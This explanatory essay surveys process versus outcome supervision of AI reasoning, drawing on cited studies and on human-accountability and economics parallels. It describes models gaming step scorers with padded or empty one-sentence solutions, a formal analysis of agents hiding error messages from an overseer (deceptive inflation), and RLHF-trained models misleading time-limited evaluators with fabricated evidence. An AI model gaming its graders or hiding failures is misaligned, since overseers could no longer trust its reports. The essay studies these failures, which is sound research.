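1. The red share is 16/64.
2. Crossing out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%.

The answer is right but the second step is wrong, because crossing out digits is not division. The same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. An overseer who grades only the answer gives full marks. One who grades the steps may do no better, depending on how she labels them:

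| Method of labelling | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert reads each step | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| A program compares each result with a worked solution | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The model continues from each step many times, and a program counts how often it gets the right answer | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Succeeds |

*MM-PRM* (2025) notes that expert labels are good but slow and expensive, so many developers count successful continuations instead. The trick passes under both cheaper methods, because 1/4 is the right value and leads to 25%. A language model judge may approve it too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of such judges, meaning they may ignore an error in the steps and look only at the final result.

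Developers train a process reward model on a sample of such labels. The model takes the problem and the steps so far as input and scores the newest step, usually between 0 and 1. The overseer also needs a rule for combining these scores into one grade. Suppose a careful scorer gives the three steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, and a careless one gives them 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Rule | Careful scorer | Careless scorer |
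| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the scores | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Take the lowest | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Take the average | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Take the last | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The rule for combining step scores into a grade affects how a model learns to write. Multiplying the scores penalizes long solutions, because twenty steps scored 0.98 each get a grade of 0.67, while five get 0.90. Averaging them lets a model dilute one bad step with several easy good ones. Using the last step's score as the grade makes sense only if the scorer estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and then the overseer is almost grading answers again.

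When step scores are multiplied or the lowest one is taken, the model also can't raise its grade by correcting a mistake. If it had then checked that 4 × 16 = 64, its grade would still be low. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found a similar problem in its automatic grader, ProofGrader. Models often try a wrong approach and then start again. ProofGrader gave almost no points to some proofs that did this and ended up fully correct, while human graders judged only the final argument. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a scorer to track where the reasoning breaks and where a later step repairs it. The better way to grade corrected mistakes depends on whether the overseer wants a correct proof or a model that makes fewer mistakes along the way.

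Once she has a grade, the overseer can have the model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Or she can use the scores as a reward. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give the standard formula for the best policy when training also penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior:

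π*(step) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(step) × exp(*r*/β).

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the original policy, *r* is the step's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and a right step and a wrong step were equally likely before training. If the right step scores 0.7 and the wrong one 0.9, the wrong step becomes about seven times as likely as the right one.

### OpenAI's comparison on competition mathematics

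*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of grading. People gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of about 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems. To get more out of each label, the researchers favored labelling solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

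"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a scorer trained on step labels with one trained on final answers. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each scorer selected the one it rated highest. The step scorer's selection had the right answer 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for the final-answer scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote. The gap between the scorers widened as they had more solutions to choose from. Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of training led to almost the same final-answer accuracy on school mathematics, so step labels seem to help more when the problems are hard.

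The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of scorer were trained on the same solutions, with labels from their large step scorer instead of from people. Step labels again produced the better scorer.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of these results, says that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment did not test this, because the scorers only chose among finished solutions. The announcement also says that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

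### The case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun had made the general argument a year earlier for Ought, a nonprofit research lab. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, an overseer can assess the reasoning behind a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects without waiting thirty years for the outcome, by checking whether the forecaster found the relevant trials, threw out the badly run ones and combined the rest sensibly.

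Ought's other reason is safety. An AI graded on results may eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to produce the result. If the overseer instead grades each step by whether it makes sense, a step that tampers with the measurement gets a good grade only if the AI can persuade her that the step makes sense.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that process-based systems may lose out commercially. Developers can nearly always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it, but the parts then stop doing what their designers understood them to do. Vision and language researchers began with structured systems and abandoned them for this kind of training. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. A reader asked why developers under pressure to get results would build in such a rule, and thought modular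 systems might instead win because a company can reuse one general vision component in many different robots.

OpenAI's comparison partly answered the commercial objection, since in mathematics the supposedly safer method also picked more correct answers. But the overseer can still approve only the steps whose purpose she understands, the same limit that Christiano accepted for approval-directed agents.

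An agent can also learn to earn a high score for its reasoning without reasoning well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a trained model to score each step brings back the gaming that automatic answer-checking had removed. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared specification instead. This works where someone can specify what a step must deliver. For example, a program can easily confirm that a step returned a list of clinical trials, but not that they were the relevant ones.

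### Training on step scores

Recent experiments have used step scores as a reward, with mixed results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty if the model's solution was much longer than the worked one.

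| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Grading steps alone gave the most right answers, almost ten percentage points more than grading answers alone. But the paper's own figures show that it gave worse reasoning, contrary to the abstract's claim that the reasoning was better. On a sample of 45 problems, the model trained on steps produced 10 logically well-formed solutions (22%), compared with 18 (40%) for the model trained on answers and 27 (60%) for the 90/10 mixture. The model trained on steps also strayed further from the length of the worked solutions. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because each matching step earned its reward separately, which gave the model little reason to make the steps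 fit together.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that rewarding both answers and reasoning steps can help. In its logic tasks, training that rewarded only answers made models worse at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from the facts). Putting 20% of the reward's weight on the steps eliminated this decline.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, replacing the answer grade with the product of a learned scorer's step scores. The smaller model solved only 31.2% of the school problems, compared with 71.1% under ordinary answer grading. The larger model's score barely fell.

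With answer grading, the model learns nothing from a group of sampled solutions if they are all wrong. At the start of training, this happened on 45.6% of the smaller model's training problems. VeriGate therefore uses the answer grade when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and the step scores only when every answer is wrong.

The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% and 12% over ordinary answer grading. In absolute terms, the average score across its six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. On one test, which has only 30 problems, the larger model's improvement from 6.67% to 10% amounts to one more solved problem.

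VeriGate also adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own score, which could encourage padding. For example, the first of eight mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each would get 4.0, more than the 3.2 for the first of four good steps scoring 0.8 each.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the step scores in a similar way. The scores only rank wrong solutions against one another, so that fluent but wrong reasoning does not gain a systematic advantage. Both methods depend on a reliable answer checker, so they are little help with the tasks Ought had in mind, such as long-range forecasts, which have no such checker.

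### Wrong steps that pass

Learned scorers are much better at recognizing good steps than bad ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues report that one leading scorer, Qwen-PRM-7B, approved 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In OpenAI's labels, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the solutions are, because one error makes a solution wrong even if it contains a dozen good steps. A scorer that approves nearly everything will therefore be right about most of the steps.

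They also prove that the two kinds of error do different damage when an overseer picks one solution from many. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong ones that the scorer passes. If it passes every correct solution, then with enough solutions to choose from, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × α).

If 20% of solutions are correct and the scorer passes 30% of the wrong ones, the chance of selecting a correct one levels off at 45%, no matter how many the model writes. If the scorer instead rejects half of the correct solutions but never passes a wrong one, 50 attempts are enough to find a correct solution more than 99% of the time.

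So wrongly rejecting good work looks fairly harmless on its own, but the proof doesn't cover a scorer that also accepts wrong solutions. Such a scorer picks a correct solution only 29% of the time, because fewer correct solutions compete with the wrong ones that passed. Wrong rejections also need to be random to be fairly harmless. If a scorer always rejects geometric proofs, writing more of them will never get one through.

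To reduce overcrediting, the paper trains scorers on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same beginning. On one benchmark, this lowered the share of wrong steps that the scorers accepted from 69% to 47%. Many of the "wrong" steps in these pairs are later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. Such a scorer could therefore mark down a model that finds the root of an equation without the usual algebra.

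### How a grader's preferences reach the agent

An overseer who prefers familiar methods can pass that preference on through a worked solution. Suppose a customer buys three notebooks at $5 each and three pens at $2 each. In the worked solution, the notebooks come to $15 and the pens to $6, for a total of $21. A model that adds 5 and 2 and multiplies the sum by 3 also gets 21, in fewer steps, but its intermediate result, 7, doesn't appear in the worked solution. Under a matching rule like the one Palandye and colleagues used, the model earns at most half marks even though its reasoning is sound.

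Language models acting as graders can do the same. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate assistants agreed with undergraduate assistants on the quality of a student's solution 87% of the time, and with a language model 67% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more harshly. It sometimes also marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's.

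Removing the worked solution can make a grader too lenient. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found that, without a reference solution or marking scheme, its grader overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. A reference solution therefore helps the grader catch such errors, though it may also bias the grader towards one method.

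Instructions may help. ProofGrader's prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), tells the grader that the reference need not be the only valid solution. The human experts in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, were told to judge whether an argument was sound, not whether it resembled the reference, and to give full credit for new methods. The study also found that language models had a negligible tendency to favor proofs written by models from their own family.

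*BiasScope* (2026) found that one small model, Qwen3-8B, when used as a grader, favored novel ideas over established ones that might work better. It also preferred answers with explanations, even when the explanations added nothing.

The preference for explanation is the bias whose effects on training researchers have studied most. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model lengthen solution steps without changing their meaning, and found that a process reward model scored the longer versions higher. They then trained a small model on scores corrected for length. It wrote shorter solutions than a model trained on the uncorrected scores, and got more of them right. The correction explicitly penalizes length, so the shorter solutions alone are weak evidence of bias, but the gain in accuracy suggests that the process reward model had been rewarding padding.

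Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found no such preference in two other scorers. Padding or rewording a solution changed their scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But when the researchers trained a small model on step scores alone, using problems from a difficult American competition, it picked up a different habit from each scorer:

- With a Skywork scorer, which estimates the chance of success, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%.
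- With a Qwen scorer, which looks for the first wrong step, the model learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it earned full marks, and accuracy fell to zero.

The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics to measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. It had been 0.25 before training, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. In an earlier test, rewording had barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions, although that test used a larger Skywork scorer. Tests on ordinary text may therefore miss scorer preferences that training exploits. The problems were far too hard for the model, which left it little to learn except how to exploit those preferences. A more capable model might have earned reward with honest solutions.

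Agrawal, Liu and Huang tested whether such habits earn higher scores only from the grader used in training. They took a model trained only on one grader's scores and had a second grader score it too.

| Training | Score from the grader used in training | Score from a different grader | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step scores alone | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

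The model trained on step scores alone had learned what one grader liked. The two models gave about the same number of right answers, so an overseer who looked only at the answers would not have noticed the difference.

Judges that reason before they grade seem less easily swayed by padding. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), such a judge kept the same verdict in 83% of cases when one response was needlessly long, compared with 74% for the same model without the reasoning.

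### A grader with a decision theory

A grader's decision theory can affect grades just as a taste for long explanations can. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who believes in EDT will accept the step "if I take one box, the million is probably there", while one who believes in CDT will consider it an error because it treats evidence as causal influence. If the grade depends only on the argument, the agent learns to argue as its overseer would.

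Now suppose she also counts the money. She gives weight λ to the argument, with 1 point for the causal case for two boxes and 0 for the evidential case for one, and weight 1 − λ to the payout in millions of dollars. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the average grades are:

- Evidential argument, one box: (1 − λ) × 0.9
- Causal argument, both boxes: λ + (1 − λ) × 0.101

Once λ is above about 44%, the agent earns more reward by writing the causal argument and taking both boxes, although taking one box pays almost nine times as much. Unless the overseer checks that the choice follows from the argument, the agent could earn still more, λ + (1 − λ) × 0.9, by writing the causal argument and then taking one box. More generally, grading written reasoning can change what an agent writes without changing what it does.

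OpenAI gave a related reason for restraint in September 2024, when it introduced its o1 reasoning model. The company wanted to monitor the model through its chain of thought, and wrote that it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. This was a marked change of emphasis from its 2023 announcement, which presented human-approved reasoning as a benefit of training.

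*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) provides some evidence that a procedure learned in one field carries over to others. Its models learned from examples to keep their probability estimates fixed, apply whatever values a problem specified and recognize when information was missing. In many cases, they did the same in fields and phrasings absent from their training. But they learned by imitation rather than from grades, and the procedure was ordinary expected-utility reasoning, so the study doesn't show that a grader's views on Newcomb's problem would carry over as easily.

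### People who have to justify their reasoning

Psychologists have compared the same two kinds of grading in people. Under process accountability, people expect to explain how they reached a judgment, and under outcome accountability they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter from 2014, notes that most real systems mix the two.

In early experiments, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people made better probability judgments when they expected to justify their procedure, but not when they had to answer for their accuracy. One explanation is that people use the available information more carefully when they have to give reasons, whereas pressure to be accurate doesn't show them how to improve.

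Later work found limits to this. de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. Process accountability consistently helped in simpler tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Having to explain oneself encourages step-by-step analysis, which helps less when the task requires recognizing a whole pattern. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no effect on either.

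Most of these experiments were short, but Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied forecasters in a tournament that lasted ten months. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

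The length of the tournament probably explains much of the difference from the early results. Unlike people who make a single set of judgments in a laboratory, the forecasters kept finding out which of their predictions had come true, so those who cared about accuracy could work out what improved it. But the forecasters held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read what they wrote became more accurate. Forecasters held accountable for both made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning alone, and gave more useful explanations than those held accountable for accuracy alone.

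### Central bankers on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provided a test with much higher stakes. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts going back years still existed. The committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, so from then on members knew outsiders would eventually read their arguments word for word.

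*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used topic-sorting software to compare what members said before and after the disclosure. Economists who study careers had argued that people prepare better when others can judge their work and their reputations depend on it. Prat's earlier model had shown that being watched can also make experts conform. Both effects should be stronger in newer members, who still had reputations to make, so the paper measured how much more they changed than their experienced colleagues. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally, such as a change in the economy.

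They found both effects. When the committee discussed the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures than before, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. When it debated what to do about interest rates, newcomers took less part and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised.

To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much colleagues went on to discuss the topics a member raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, so their better preparation seems to have outweighed their conformity. The test is indirect, because colleagues can take up a point without setting a better interest rate.

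## What the agent learns about the parts the overseer cannot see

Most overseers see only part of what the agent did or caused, which is called partial observation. For example, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages behind it. Similarly, the Federal Open Market Committee's transcripts record what members said in the meeting, but nothing they agreed on beforehand. The overseer fills in what she can't see from her beliefs and grades what she thinks happened.

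Training teaches the agent to raise the value that the overseer infers from what she sees. The agent can do this by improving its work in ways she can see, but also by hiding failures or spending time making successes more visible. Work that has no effect on what she sees gets no reward, so the agent shifts its effort towards what she can see.

### True return and inferred return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the agent's attempts, a program infers from their choices how much each attempt is worth, and that value becomes the reward. If people see everything, enough comparisons reveal the true values up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

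Let *s* be everything that happens in one attempt and *G*(*s*) its true return, the total reward the overseer would give if she saw it all. She sees only *O*(*s*), such as a log file, and has a belief *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) about what may have happened. The return she infers is

*G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′).

A program written as though the overseer saw everything uses the inferred return, *G*<sub>obs</sub>, in place of the true return. Training then selects the policy π with the highest average inferred return, *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π), even if another policy has a higher average true return, *J*(π).

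The overseer can err in two directions:

- Overestimation error: *E*<sup>+</sup>(*s*) = max(0, *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) − *G*(*s*))
- Underestimation error: *E*<sup>−</sup>(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*))

Writing *Ē*<sup>+</sup>(π) and *Ē*<sup>−</sup>(π) for the averages under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behavior relative to a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>:

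- **Deceptive inflation:** *Ē*<sup>+</sup>(π) > *Ē*<sup>+</sup>(π<sub>ref</sub>) and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>). The overseer overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
- **Overjustification:** *Ē*<sup>−</sup>(π) < *Ē*<sup>−</sup>(π<sub>ref</sub>) and *J*(π) < *J*(π<sub>ref</sub>). The overseer underestimates the agent less, but the true return falls.

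The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next, but uses the whole hour to show how much work they did. The definitions of overjustification and deceptive inflation don't require intention, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without having any idea what the overseer believes.

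Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. Take a policy that is best by *J*<sub>obs</sub> but not by *J*, and compare it with one that is best by *J* but not by *J*<sub>obs</sub>. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows from the identity

*J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) − *J*(π) = *Ē*<sup>+</sup>(π) − *Ē*<sup>−</sup>(π).

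The trained policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so *J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* is larger for the trained policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. More overestimation together with a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower *J* is called overjustification.

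### The hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets up a computer. It earns 1 point for installing the graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the graphics chip, which adds 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The overseer reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, but the overseer dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5.

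When the log confirms the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped there (1 point) or tried, failed and hidden the error (−5 points). Suppose the overseer thinks these equally likely, so she values a silent log at −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| Policy | True return | Inferred return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
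| Try CUDA and log any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors because the overseer gives a visible failure −4 and a silent log −2. This is deceptive inflation, since she overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 on average. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at *h*, she gives a silent log 1 − 6*h*, so leaving errors visible scores higher only when *h* is above 5/6. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agent switched policies exactly where the theory predicted.

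Making the overseer more suspicious isn't a safe remedy, though. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the overseer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the overseer would infer a return of −4.4. If the agent instead tries CUDA with errors logged, the true and inferred returns are both −2.5, so training selects that option. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, in effect to show that it isn't hiding anything, a behavior called overjustification.

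When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, training doesn't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the overseer is. Trying CUDA and hiding any error always earns more than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same silent log as stopping does, and some attempts visibly succeed.

A second example reverses the logging. After installing Python, the agent can install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which is worth 5 points if it succeeds and costs 1 if it fails. Now success is silent and failure shows. The agent can request a detailed log that proves success, but the overseer doesn't want to read it, which costs 1 point. With a 50% chance of success, the averages beyond the value of Python itself are:

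| Policy | True return | Inferred, if she is 90% sure silence means success | Inferred, if she is 10% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install it quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install it with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An overseer who takes silence as a sign of success trains the agent to skip the installation, while one who suspects that silence means skipped work trains it to write logs she doesn't want. Installing quietly is the best policy, but it never gets the highest reward, because skipping the installation produces the same silence with no risk of a visible failure.

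### When knowing the overseer's beliefs helps

In both examples, the learning program wrongly treated the overseer as having seen everything. If it is given her beliefs about what a silent log means, it can treat her value for that log as an average over the possibilities and solve for the values that were averaged. Suppose she thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a quiet success or no attempt, and values it at 2.5 points more than Python alone. A quiet success must then be worth 5 points more than Python alone. The program can calculate the value of Python alone from other logs where the same steps are visible, so her feedback determines the true return completely.

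The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The overseer's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, her choices are consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with a value of 0 for a success with errors left visible and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. A program that settles on the second pair of values will teach the agent to suppress errors, even though its model of her beliefs is exact.

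Lang and colleagues prove that another return function fits all the feedback exactly when it has the form *G* + *G*′ + *c*, where *G* is the true return function, *c* is a constant, and *G*′ is a return function that averages to zero under the overseer's beliefs, whatever she observes. They call the set of all such *G*′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the true objective can be recovered from the feedback by knowing her beliefs, and small mistakes about her beliefs lead only to small mistakes about the return. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can identify the true objective, and in one constructed case a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ignoring her beliefs.

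In four versions of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a program that knew the overseer's beliefs found it in three. One of those three still had some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

An overseer who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would also infer the correct average return. If the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors, she would know that every silent log meant a failure. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, so her beliefs about it may be out of date.

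Nobody can list what a person believes about every possible log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes representing a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks the agent's behavior shows each one. The program would then assign the feedback to the behavior the person believes occurred, rather than to what the agent did. The work is theoretical, so it does not establish how accurately anyone could measure such beliefs.

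### Paying for one task out of two

Economists reached a similar conclusion about employees much earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) discussed the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

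A small version of the model with invented numbers shows how both can be right. A teacher puts effort *t*<sub>1</sub> into tested skills and *t*<sub>2</sub> into untested ones. She enjoys some teaching of each kind, so she does both without a bonus. Her personal cost is

*C* = ½*t*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>2</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> − 6*t*<sub>1</sub> − 6*t*<sub>2</sub>.

The term with both efforts makes the tasks compete, because working harder at one makes the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus of α for each unit of tested effort, she increases each effort until one more unit costs her exactly what it pays:

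- Tested skills: *t*<sub>1</sub> + ½*t*<sub>2</sub> − 6 = α
- Untested skills: *t*<sub>2</sub> + ½*t*<sub>1</sub> − 6 = 0

The solution is *t*<sub>1</sub> = 4 + (4/3)α and *t*<sub>2</sub> = 4 − (2/3)α, so for every two units of tested effort the bonus adds, it takes away one untested unit. Suppose a unit of tested effort is worth 3 to the school. The last two columns give the value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost. They leave out the bonus because it only moves money between the school and the teacher.

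| Bonus | Tested effort | Untested effort | Net value if untested effort is worth nothing | Net value if it is worth 6 a unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 42 | 54 |

If only the tested skills matter, the school should pay the full 3. If a unit of untested effort is worth 6, the best bonus is zero, although the bonus does make her work harder in total. When the test measures effort without error, Holmström and Milgrom's general formula is

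α = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>,

where *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of one more unit of each effort. The fraction, calculated from how quickly the costs rise, is the untested effort lost for each unit of tested effort gained, which is ½ here. The argument for a weak bonus therefore doesn't depend on luck or an unreliable test. If the two tasks helped each other, the fraction would be negative and the best bonus would be higher than 3.

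The result is more extreme when the agent has a single pool of hours to spend on either task. Any bonus, however small, then leads the agent to spend all its hours on the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a home-repair contractor. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, a fixed fee is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest having one employee do the measurable tasks for a bonus and another do the rest on a salary.

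Their field evidence concerns the contracts firms choose. Many electronic components firms used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus, although the stores are otherwise very similar. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither study varied a bonus and measured what happened to the neglected task, so the evidence that strong pay draws effort away is indirect.

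*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. The model's fixed wage doesn't carry over to training, because an agent that earns the same reward whatever it does learns nothing. The nearest equivalent to a weak bonus is probably a strong penalty for drifting from the original policy, which would preserve any good habits the agent already had in the parts of its work that nobody grades.

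### Overseers with three minutes

A time limit can restrict an overseer's view as much as a missing log. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers compared the models' output before and after RLHF.

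Automatic graders supplied the reward in training. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two graders, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments in this task. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

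| Task and grader | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong output that people approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. They also wrote tangled programs that were harder to read. One such program passed all the tests its evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting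 in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training. The automatic graders for the passage task never received the passage. The model received so little of it that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the graders couldn't check its answers, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing.

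Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the general-preference grader the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned to do little better than guess, although training no longer raised its reward while lowering its accuracy. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring the passage.

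Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which Wen and colleagues had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's results still show that people can approve more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but they are much weaker evidence than they first seemed of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that models trained on users' feedback have misled people in real products.

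### Feedback after simulated hindsight

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about televisions can't check its answers until the television arrives. If she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, her rating is based on what she expects to receive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until after a simulated purchase.

In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Her true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying twice the lowest suitable price for a suitable television scored 0.5. A large language model played the customer in training and simulated what she would find out after buying.

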